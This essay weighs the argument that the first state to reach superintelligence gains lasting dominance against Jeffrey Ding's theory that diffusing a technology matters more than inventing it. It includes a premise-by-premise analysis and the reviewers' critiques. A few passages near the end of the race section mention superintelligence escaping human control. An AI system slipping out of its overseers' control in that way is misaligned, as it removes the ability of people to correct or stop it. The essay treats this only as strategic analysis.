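# Diffusion theories of technological power and the race to superintelligence

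## The argument that the first state to superintelligence gains lasting dominance

Companies and governments are spending heavily to build AI that can do most mental work, and strategists disagree about what a country gains by getting there first. Some hold that the first state with AI far more capable than any person would gain a lead in weapons and wealth that no other country could close. Others argue from the history of great powers that countries have risen by using a broadly useful technology throughout their economies, and that inventing it first mattered much less. A government that accepts the first view will concentrate on its leading laboratories and on keeping chips away from rivals, while one that accepts the second will focus more on training engineers and helping ordinary firms adopt the technology.

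The view that a head start in AI brings lasting dominance has influential supporters in Washington. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024 to acquire human-level AI. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is running the same race, at least in public. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that Americans and their associates had created and promoted the story of a race almost entirely by themselves.

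### Terms

A *general-purpose technology* keeps improving, finds use in most industries and leads to further inventions in them. Electricity, the standard example, lit homes, drove factory machinery and made radio possible. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first use to routine use across an economy or a military, as when electric motors spread from a few factories to nearly all of them.

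*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. A system that could work as a tax lawyer, a chemist and a software engineer, each as well as a competent human, would go a long way toward meeting this definition. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

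*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which might then find an even cheaper way to train the next one. An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by this loop.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A state that could destroy every rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation would have such a lead.

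### The argument in five premises

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the head-start view the "dominance doctrine" and divides it into three stages: automated AI research produces an insurmountable lead in AI, the lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, and the holder uses that advantage to neutralise opponents. Dividing the argument into more steps makes it easier to see which step a given objection applies to.

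1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Self-improvement then turns a lead of months into a very large gap in capability.
3. The gap quickly becomes military or economic power.
4. Rivals cannot copy, steal, sabotage or catch up in time.
5. The advantage lasts.

The steps of the argument can fail separately. A state could have the best models but an army that cannot use them, in which case premises 1 and 2 would be true and premise 3 false. It could also gain a large advantage and then lose it if a spy stole the model.

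Bostrom's book gave the argument much of its vocabulary. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the claim that reaching superintelligence first could let a state, or even a private group, take over the world. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, turned the idea into a programme for the United States in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, especially in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to profit if investors believed him.

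Two later texts come from people close to the industry. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper accepts much of the reasoning but rejects the race. The most recent text is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It describes two ways the competition between the United States and China could stand in that year. Anthropic also has an interest, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants Washington to restrict.

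| Premise | Situational Awareness | Hendrycks and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does AI research | Yes | Yes, though unwise for now | Yes, increasingly |
| 2. Months become a very large gap | Yes | Possible | A lead of 12 to 24 months, and growing |
| 3. The gap quickly becomes power | Within years, perhaps months | Possible, but industry and adoption set the pace | "Weeks, not years" for some military uses |
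| 4. Rivals cannot keep up | Only if laboratories become secure | No | Only if Washington closes loopholes |
| 5. The advantage lasts | Yes | For years or indefinitely, if anyone gets it | A durable lead, with no finish line |

### From automated research to a large gap

The supply of able researchers limits how fast AI improves today. Once an AI can do their job, its owner can run thousands of copies around the clock. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times, which on paper would supply the labour of a million people. They call this fully autonomous research an "intelligence recursion", to distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. They then suppose that the overall speed-up is only tenfold, in which case a decade of AI development would still take only a year.

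In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in less than one. He expects this progress to let a laboratory get at least 100,000 times as much out of the same chips. He compares the gain to the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He acknowledges that limited computing power for experiments, tasks that still need people, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are obstacles, but he doesn't think any of them would definitively slow progress.

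Researchers at Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tested a narrower version of premise 2, in which only the software improves and the stock of chips stays fixed. In their model, the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and the first fully automated AI developers could produce dramatically better systems within months. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each training run takes months. The researchers consider both obstacles serious but find workarounds plausible. Their claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's and depends on the model's assumptions about how research effort turns into progress.

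Expert opinion does not rule out the premise. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half of participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey's forecast was a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts have since shifted to much earlier dates.

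A lead of months could become a very large gap if AI automates research. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and the leader's research speeds up tenfold when it automates. In the six months before the follower automates too, the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If each round of improvement then makes the next one faster, the leader keeps pulling away. If the speed-up stays at tenfold, the gap stays at about five years' worth of progress. If improvement hits a ceiling, the follower closes most of the gap within months of the leader reaching it. Amadori and colleagues, describing the doctrine, write that any gap "could only grow over time", which is true only in the accelerating case. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that the rounds must come fast enough and must not quickly level off.

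Anthropic relies on a slower mechanism that doesn't require an intelligence explosion. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and this feedback speeds up as AI does more of the research. An advantage in computing power thus "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into "a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a more modest lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so that China would not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030.

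### From capability to power

Aschenbrenner's main historical illustration for premise 3 is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but a US-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technical lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would make a century's worth of progress in military technology in less than a decade.

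Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War supports only part of his argument. It shows how much a large technical lead matters in battle once an army has the weapons, crews and training, all of which the coalition had spent years acquiring. It gives no evidence about how long a state would need to turn a superintelligence's designs into equipment in the field. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would speed this up, with automated factories raising growth to tens of percent a year and producing interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. He grants that unknown frictions could slow all this, but still expects armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years".

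He also describes a much faster path. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, perhaps before anyone has deployed the new systems broadly. His examples are hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders and their families, and new biological weapons. These matter to the dispute over diffusion because they need few factories and few trained users, so a state that had them could skip much of the slow work of spreading a technology through an army or an economy. But no state has yet disabled a major power's military by hacking alone, so this path is extrapolated from assumptions about what superintelligence would be.

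Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this argument, since a rival that can still retaliate has not lost. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, that tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar possibilities, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart these approaches and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other writers answer that people guessing at what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That reply weakens confident predictions that a superintelligence could defeat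 a deterrent as much as it weakens confident denials.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede a good deal to diffusion theories, writing that a state that pioneers a breakthrough can fall behind if it fails to integrate it into actual operations. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany surpassed it in the Second by adopting tanks systematically. Even if a superintelligence supplied the plans for a complete missile defence, how fast a country could build it might still depend on its existing industry. They also expect economic power to depend on both how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

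Anthropic makes the boldest claim about speed, that when a new model gains an ability in autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, the regime that controls the model can field it in "weeks, not years". Anthropic adds that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The paper's best figure is that the makers of the Firefox browser, with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But they were a software team repairing its own code. A drone force also needs airframes, radios, operators and a doctrine for using them, so "weeks" is far easier to believe for hacking than for swarms.

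### Whether rivals can keep up

Premise 4 has fewer defenders than one might expect. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic treat it as something policy must bring about, and Hendrycks and colleagues deny it.

Aschenbrenner expects Western laboratories, by default, to stay well ahead in algorithms, by a margin equivalent to as much as ten or even a hundred times more computing power. But he thinks their security is so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms. Worse for his argument, China could also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With a stolen copy of an automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first if it took fewer precautions. He also doubts that hardware would hold China back for long. He noted in 2024 that China could already make serviceable chips, and that in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity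 capacity as the United States has in total. His premise 4 therefore depends on America locking down its laboratories very soon.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that no such lockdown would work against a great power. Keeping out the most capable states could take years, and it would drive away talent, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Besides stealing the technology, a rival that feared a monopoly could tamper with training data through an insider, hack the systems that cool the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build and still leave it open to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They conclude that if the United States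 raced to build superintelligence, it would provoke an attack that stopped the project.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Cyberattacks might fail, and neither nuclear power seems likely to bomb the other over what looks like harmless computing. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm a government at least as much. If the threat of sabotage is weak, premise 4 becomes somewhat more plausible, though theft would still be possible.

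Anthropic argues that the outcome depends on US policy. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and says the gap is this small because Chinese laboratories get around export controls and copy American models. It expects the lead to grow to 12 to 24 months if the United States stops both, and the two countries to be nearly level if it does not. Anthropic was more confident in an earlier pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. Its May 2026 estimate for China gives little sign of that so far.

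### World domination or a durable edge

Writers on the race use the word "dominance" for two different outcomes. Hendrycks and colleagues call the first "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. They call the second "strategic monopoly", in which a state would have complete control, with the nuclear balance overturned and rivals subject to its will.

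Aschenbrenner makes the strong claim, world domination, which is also the outcome Bostrom's term describes. The claim needs all five premises in their most demanding form. The gap must be wide enough to defeat nuclear arsenals, and the winner must then make its position permanent. According to Amadori and colleagues, the winner would do this by using threats or force to stop every other AI programme on earth. The result would be what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Premise 5, in this form, therefore depends as much on a government's willingness to coerce nuclear-armed rivals as on technology.

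Aschenbrenner would rather bargain with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win the race, it would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a regime that limits the spread of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that he too readily assumes China would refrain from a preventive war while it was losing, and that the United States could then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

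The weak claim is that the first state gains a durable edge, and Anthropic comes closest to it. Anthropic expects a continuing struggle for advantage, in which a country ahead by 12 to 24 months has time to shape the rules for AI, strengthen its defences and attract allies. It does not forecast world conquest in its paper, and it writes that calling the contest a "race" can give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has sometimes sounded closer to the strong claim. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that democracies might turn superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended.

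An objection can defeat one of these claims and leave the other standing. If Fearon is right that submarines and missiles will survive, nobody achieves a strategic monopoly, but a state could still hold a large lead in cyberwarfare, intelligence and weapons design. Doubts about an intelligence explosion can also leave the weak claim standing, because Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a recursion could outpace rivals even if its improvements were not explosive, and Anthropic's mechanism depends mainly on chips. The weak claim is more vulnerable to slow adoption, since a lead of 12 to 24 months is worth much less if firms and armies need longer than that to put a new model to use.

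Both claims also assume that the winning state controls what it has built. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption divides those who expect dominance from those who expect superintelligence to escape human control altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if anyone starts a full-speed recursion with present methods, loss of control is "highly likely and the default". Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 therefore has reason to fear the race as well as to run it, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that it should be feared.

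Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability through the economic change). It ranks intelligence first because better models drive adoption and sales, but says that intelligence alone is not sufficient. If China deployed slightly weaker models faster across its economy and security services, and sold them cheaply abroad, it could gain advantages that "overcome an intelligence deficit". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose diffusion theory is the main rival to the race argument, has responded to the paper. Much of his point already appears in the darker of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, in which China's models trail America's by only a few months, Beijing's drive for adoption has paid off, and the balance of power is shifting toward China. In that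 scenario the democracies have no security advantage in AI, "despite having developed the technology first".

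## The theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University set out his diffusion theory in 2024, in an article in *International Studies Quarterly* and a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding (2021) developed an earlier version in his Oxford doctoral thesis. Scholars had long agreed that technological revolutions change which country has the leading economy, but Ding thought they had paid surprisingly little attention to how this happens. Most relied on leading-sector theory, which has much in common with the race argument.

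### Leading-sector theory

According to leading-sector theory, a state rises by dominating one or two new, fast-growing industries. The state earns monopoly profits until other countries can make the same goods, and those profits pay for further investment and military strength. British cotton textiles and German chemicals are the usual examples.

The economist Raymond Vernon supplied part of the reasoning in 1966 with his *product cycle*. A new product starts out in a rich country, where its makers can change the design quickly and are close to customers who can afford it. Once the design settles, firms move production to other rich countries and later to poorer ones. The inventor's profitable monopoly is therefore temporary, and the country that invented the product may end up importing it.

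The political scientist Robert Gilpin used this idea to explain why dominant states decline. He argued that a dominant state depends on its lead in the newest industries and weakens as its technology reaches rivals, unless it keeps creating new industries. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), George Modelski and William Thompson traced waves of growth, each about half a century long and starting with a burst of innovation in a few industries. They argued that the country at the centre of these waves earned enough to pay for a navy with global reach. In these accounts, diffusion mostly means technology spreading abroad, which is bad for the leader. Ding instead studies diffusion inside a country, which he considers the main source of its strength.

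*The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) argues that leaders in both Washington and Beijing still think in leading-sector terms. It cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping said that "disruptive technological innovation" could change history, and Joe Biden's promise that America would "own the future". In the race argument, too, one pioneer gains early and has secrets to protect. But its defenders expect superintelligence to do research for every industry, which cotton mills and dye works could not do. Evidence against leading-sector theory therefore counts only partly against the race argument.

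### How the two theories differ

Ding named four differences in a podcast interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE, *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025).

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology shifts economic power | Soon after the breakthrough | Often decades later |
| Where a country gains its advantage | In innovation, by being first and keeping rivals out | In diffusion, by spreading the technology further at home |
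| Which industries become more productive | One or two new ones | Many, old and new |
| Which institutions matter most | Elite research, and protection against leaks | Training for large numbers of engineers, and common standards |

*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a sympathetic review of the book from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compares the first theory to a sprint and the second to a marathon. The comparison captures the difference in timing but omits breadth, which much of Ding's case depends on. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that a technology matters only once it reaches its potential users, who in the case of something like electricity include nearly every sector of the economy.

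A modest improvement across most of an economy can add more to growth than a rapid improvement in one industry. A country's productivity growth is roughly the sum of each industry's growth multiplied by its share of the economy. If a new industry makes up 5% of the economy and its productivity rises by 10% a year, it adds half a percentage point to national growth. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity by only 1% a year, but across 80% of the economy, adds 0.8 points. The new industry would add more, a full point, if its productivity rose by 20% a year. A small industry can therefore matter more than a modest improvement nearly everywhere, but only if it improves very fast. Whether any leading sector has done so is a historical question, so the arithmetic alone does not prove Ding right.

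Ding's theory connects these differences in a sequence. A general-purpose technology is crude at first and useful for only a few tasks. Firms in other industries then spend many years working out how to use it. Countries differ in how well they do this, mainly because some have far more people who can apply the technology. Eventually productivity rises across most industries in the country that has spread the technology furthest, and if its advantage lasts, that country becomes the economic leader.

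### Why the gains come late

Ding's account of the delay builds on an economics paper. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) argues that a general-purpose technology is worth little by itself. Industries that use it must make their own inventions, which economists call *complementary* because the inventions and the technology make each other more valuable. A better electric motor gives a sewing-machine maker more reason to design a motorised model, and sales of motorised sewing machines give the motor maker more reason to improve the motor.

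In their model, an industry's payoff, V(z, T), depends on the quality of the shared technology, *z*, and on the industry's own technology for using it, *T*. The two are complements, meaning that ∂²V/∂z∂T is positive, so a rise in either one increases the return on improving the other. Once both sides are improving, progress on one speeds up progress on the other. But both sides can also end up waiting, since neither gains much by moving alone.

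A worthwhile improvement can fail to happen, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a better motor would cost $10 million to develop, and ten industries could each gain $3 million from it if each first spent $1 million redesigning its machines. Society would be better off, since the total gain would be $30 million and the total cost $20 million. But if the motor maker can charge each industry only $900,000, it would take in $9 million on a $10 million investment, so it does not build the motor. The industries have no reason to redesign their machines for a motor that may never exist.

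Each industry also benefits when other industries adopt, because revenue from a larger market pays for further improvements, but no single firm counts that benefit when it decides whether to invest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that when makers and users deal only through ordinary market sales, innovation may come "too little, too late". They added that progress slows everywhere when each side struggles to forecast what the other will develop. Long-term contracts, large early customers such as a defence ministry, and engineers who move between the two sides can all help.

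Reorganising a firm around a technology takes longer than gaining access to it. In the ECIPE interview, Ding distinguished firms that merely have access to a technology from those that adopt it intensively by changing how they work. He gave the example of Chinese hospitals announcing that they had integrated the AI model DeepSeek, which he called a publicity stunt. Intensive adoption may require new layouts, retrained staff and overcoming resistance from people who benefit from the old methods. The electric dynamo took about four decades to raise productivity across the American economy.

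Ding dates the present wave of AI to 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet showed that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, could beat older methods. He therefore does not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it earliest. This extrapolates from a few earlier technologies, and he grants that the lag has "shrunk a little bit" over time. But he points out that people also expected computers to spread quickly, and they took decades to show up clearly in productivity figures.

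### Skill infrastructure

The lag matters to the balance of power largely because it differs between countries. Ding argues that these differences come from *skill infrastructure*, the education, training and standards bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology.

When a technology is new, few engineers understand it, because schools do not yet teach it. A factory owner who wants to use it must find someone who understands both the technology and the factory. If only a few experts have this knowledge, the technology spreads only as fast as they can reach new factories. Once schools teach it as a standard subject, thousands of ordinary engineers can apply it in many industries. Standards also help, since an engineer who knows one common screw thread or software interface can work with many firms' equipment.

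Education also matters in leading-sector theory, but depth matters more than breadth. On that theory, a country should train the best scientists it can and stop their discoveries from leaking abroad. On Ding's theory, a country with fewer brilliant chemists can overtake one with more if it trains many more competent chemical engineers. He believes the United States overtook Germany this way before the First World War.

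Many institutions besides schools affect diffusion, including banks, patent law and competition policy. Ding concentrates on skills partly because he thinks human capital affects all the others and is one of the biggest bottlenecks to adoption. This choice makes the theory easier to test, but it could make skills look more important than they are. A country with excellent engineering schools may also have deep capital markets and firms free to reorganise, and it is hard to separate these causes using a handful of historical cases.

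To roughly estimate how many universities can train AI engineers, Ding sets a deliberately low bar, counting those that employ at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. The United States had 159 such universities and China had 29. He also counts research papers with authors from both industry and universities to measure how well inventors and users are connected, and the United States leads there too. Both measures are indirect. The first doesn't account for how many engineers each university trains, and one large Chinese university could produce more than several small American colleges.

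The theory leads to different policies from the race argument. Ding wants Washington to give community colleges more support to train workers in AI, and to fund applied technology centres that test products for firms without research departments. He also favours the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal programme that sends specialists to help smaller manufacturers adopt new methods. He does not oppose spending on elite laboratories, and he concedes that it would indirectly help adoption. But he objects that governments recommend more research spending for every strategic technology, whatever the bottleneck.

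### The outcome the theory explains

Ding acknowledged to ECIPE that his book's title is broader than its argument. Supposing that technology drove Britain's rise, he asks how it helped Britain become more productive than France and the Netherlands. He does not claim to explain everything that made Britain a great power. The outcome he explains is a sustained productivity lead over other advanced economies, usually lasting several decades.

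Ding chose productivity because he considers it the key to long-term growth. He draws on historians such as Paul Kennedy to argue that countries first become economic leaders and then turn their wealth into military and diplomatic influence, a process that is also slow. His theory does not account for a state gaining a sudden military advantage from a technology its own economy has barely adopted. For example, it could not be used to predict whether a new cyberweapon designed to disable a rival's armed forces would succeed next month.

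Ding also grants that one country can lead in both inventing and spreading a technology. The inventor may have an advantage in spreading it, because it has the first experts and customers. When one country leads in both, the two theories predict the same winner, so the case cannot show which mechanism was responsible. The most useful cases are those in which different countries led in innovation and adoption, as Japan and the United States arguably did with electronics and computers.

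He also leaves to future research whether digital technology spreads differently from machinery and whether the overall pace of technological change has sped up. Both questions matter for AI, which runs on computers and networks that most firms already have. In ECIPE's interview he cited a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new technology now crosses borders faster between leading firms, while the gap between those firms and other firms in their own countries has widened. If that pattern holds for AI, following a foreign inventor will be fairly easy, and the hard part will be getting the technology into ordinary firms at home.

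### Objections from reviewers

In October 2025, the journal *Asia Policy* published *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply. The reviewers mostly accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors, but they question how far the theory can guide anyone who does not already know how events turned out.

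Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues that the theory works only in retrospect. Unless we can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose, he writes, separating them from leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". If green energy had turned out to be the more widely used technology, countries might have needed different institutions. Ding replies that researchers can identify such technologies early, though not perfectly. He points to work by Sergio Petralia, who takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical fields they fall into. This answers the objection reasonably well for breadth of use but less well for economic effect, since a technology can appear in many kinds of patent without ever raising productivity much.

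Drezner also objects that politicians have little reason to act on the causes of a shift in economic leadership if the shift comes decades later. Ding offers the workforce provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, as a counterexample, provided that Washington carries them out in full. He adds that research can at least warn leaders against harmful steps, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He says his job was to find out how technology affects great powers, and that it is up to policymakers to put the answer into practice. That is a fair defence of the theory's truth, but it does not resolve Drezner's complaint about its usefulness.

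Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, raise a more serious problem for the theory. They ask for a clearer account of what separates effective from ineffective skill infrastructure before the results are known. If we call a country's training system good because its technology spread, we cannot then use the training system to explain the spread. Ding admits that he does not specify the precise arrangements. He says their form has changed, from evening lectures at British mechanics' institutes to university degrees in computer science, but their function is still to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge. Defining skill infrastructure by its function still carries some risk of circularity. Counting engineers or courses before productivity diverges reduces that risk, and Ding tries to do this by counting the universities that can train AI engineers.

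Wei and Solingen also think Ding gives too little attention to politics and the international system. They note that governments sometimes block a technology that could spread, citing the Trump administration's efforts against renewable energy. A country may also depend on foreign software platforms, standards or suppliers that limit how far it can adopt a technology. Ding responds to the point about domestic politics. Policies that spread a technology have many scattered beneficiaries, who lobby less effectively than a single favoured industry, and he suggests that decentralised education systems might handle this problem better. He does not answer the point about foreign dependence, which could matter a great deal for AI, since a country that cannot buy enough chips cannot run AI throughout its economy, however many engineers it trains.

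Ding tries to explain why Japan did not overtake the United States, but David Kang, of the University of Southern California, thinks Japan never had a realistic chance because it had far fewer people. China, with four times America's population, could match the American economy with a quarter of its output per person. Ding replies that he measures power by size and efficiency together, and that a country with a large population must also spend money on welfare and domestic security that it cannot then spend on power abroad. By his figures, Japan reached about 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output in the early 1990s, while China's total is now around 65%.

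Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's and its total output at 71%, which would make its output per person about 40% higher than America's, but he puts it 15% lower. The two output figures probably use different ways of converting yen into dollars, so his comparison with China is less reliable than it looks. Kang's point also matters for the race to superintelligence. Armies and data centres depend on a country's total output as well as its efficiency, so a country could lose the contest Ding describes and still be able to outbuild its rival.

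Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks what counts as successful adoption, and by whose measure. He writes that systems that look coherent from a capital city are often patchy in use, and that officials tend to overstate them. Ding's reply mentions the question without answering it, but his own distinction between shallow and intensive adoption makes it important. A survey of whether firms "use AI" would count a firm where one employee tried a chatbot the same as a firm that redesigned a factory around automated inspection.

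### Which premises the theory addresses

Ding's theory applies most directly to the third of the race argument's five premises, that a gap in capability quickly becomes military or economic power. If economic power depends on thousands of firms reorganising and on engineers who take years to train, a country with a far better model would still have to wait for most of the gains. The theory is a much weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's faster path to power, through hacking and new biological weapons, because that path hardly depends on diffusion.

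The theory is also relevant to part of the fourth premise, that rivals cannot keep up. Ding argues that earlier industrial revolutions show no country can monopolise a foundational technology, and that the United States therefore cannot cut China off from AI. His evidence concerns know-how that spread through trade, travel and copying, but Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month American lead depends on a shortage of advanced chips, which a rival cannot overcome by reading papers. The theory also does not cover theft of a finished model or sabotage of a data centre.

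Ding's theory does not address the second premise, that self-improvement turns a lead of months into a very large gap. It explains what countries do with a technology once it exists, and takes the technology's rate of improvement as given. Wei and Solingen came closest to raising the issue when they asked whether AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and its "self-replication" could drive its spread. Ding's reply covers the politics of training, the comparison with Japan and the theory's use to policymakers, but does not address their question.

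## How diffusion theory is used against the race, and whether it ignores self-improvement

In late May 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic published its scenarios for 2028, Ding briefly answered the question Wei and Solingen had put to him in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI. He accused Anthropic of relying on seven unfounded assumptions, including that powerful AI will spread almost as soon as it exists. He gave one paragraph to the possibility that AI will improve itself.

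Critics who draw on the history of technology, as Ding does, raise three objections to the race and often mix them in one article. They say that adoption decides who gains from superintelligence, that superintelligence is far off, or that no country keeps a technological lead for long. Evidence of rapid self-improvement would weaken some of these objections much more than others.

| Objection | How it treats self-improvement | What would defeat it |
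|---|---|---|
| Adoption decides who gains, even if superintelligence arrives | Survives it, at least in the civilian economy | AI that does most of the work of adoption, or a path to power that needs few users |
| Superintelligence is far off | Denies it, at least for now | AI that soon takes over most AI research |
| No country keeps a technological lead for long | Assumes it away, if the evidence is past technologies | A lead that speeds up the leader's next advance, and that rivals cannot steal |

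### Adoption decides, even if superintelligence arrives

Ding mainly disputes Anthropic's claim that a regime could field a new model's military abilities in weeks. He replies that in his book he found slow adoption across more than ten general-purpose technologies, and that electricity took decades to change armies. Anthropic's "weeks" comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding says a lot of evidence shows that people have overhyped AI in drones, and that many problems remain before armies can use AI drones on a large scale.

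Ding thinks the case for restricting chip exports to China weakens if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, as earlier technologies would suggest. That would give China time to build its own advanced chip industry, and suppliers time to reorganise beyond the reach of future controls. He also denies that China would win on adoption if its models caught up. The share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing, for example, is half the American share.

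Ding then concedes that AI could differ from past technologies, "especially if recursive self-improvement accelerates capabilities development and diffusion". He answers with a single example, from Lopopolo's (2026) *Harness engineering*. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, initially three engineers, decided from the start to build a software product without writing any code themselves. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. Early progress was slow because the agent lacked the tools and instructions it needed, so the engineers' main job became designing its working environment, specifying what they wanted and building checks on the results. Codex also copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Ding asks his readers to imagine making such adjustments across a whole economy or military, and concludes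 that it will take time.

He leaves out how the team solved its problem. Cleaning up by hand "didn't scale", so the engineers wrote their standards into the project as rules and set agents to look for violations and propose repairs. A person could review most of these repairs in under a minute. After five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI, and output per engineer had risen as the team grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but this is a company's estimate of its own product's value, and no second team built the same software by hand for comparison.

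The project supports Ding's view that even expert users must reorganise before they get much out of a general-purpose technology. It gives weaker support to his view that this takes a long time, because the reorganisation took months and agents took over much of the cleaning up. But a software team inside an AI company is probably the easiest case, and a hospital or an army would likely need longer. Lopopolo warns against assuming that others will get the same results without a similar investment, and he does not know whether code written this way will stay coherent over several years.

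The example also does not address the race argument's second premise. Ding uses it to show that organisations adapt slowly to AI, but a laboratory could automate its own research without waiting for any other organisation to adapt. A reader who said that Ding's book had shaped their view of how AI spreads made a similar complaint beneath the post: "One sentence aside, it's dismissive of the possibility that recursive self-improvement can happen." This is a little unfair, since Ding admits the possibility and offers evidence about it, but he does not consider what would follow if one country's AI became vastly more capable while everyone was still adopting the previous generation.

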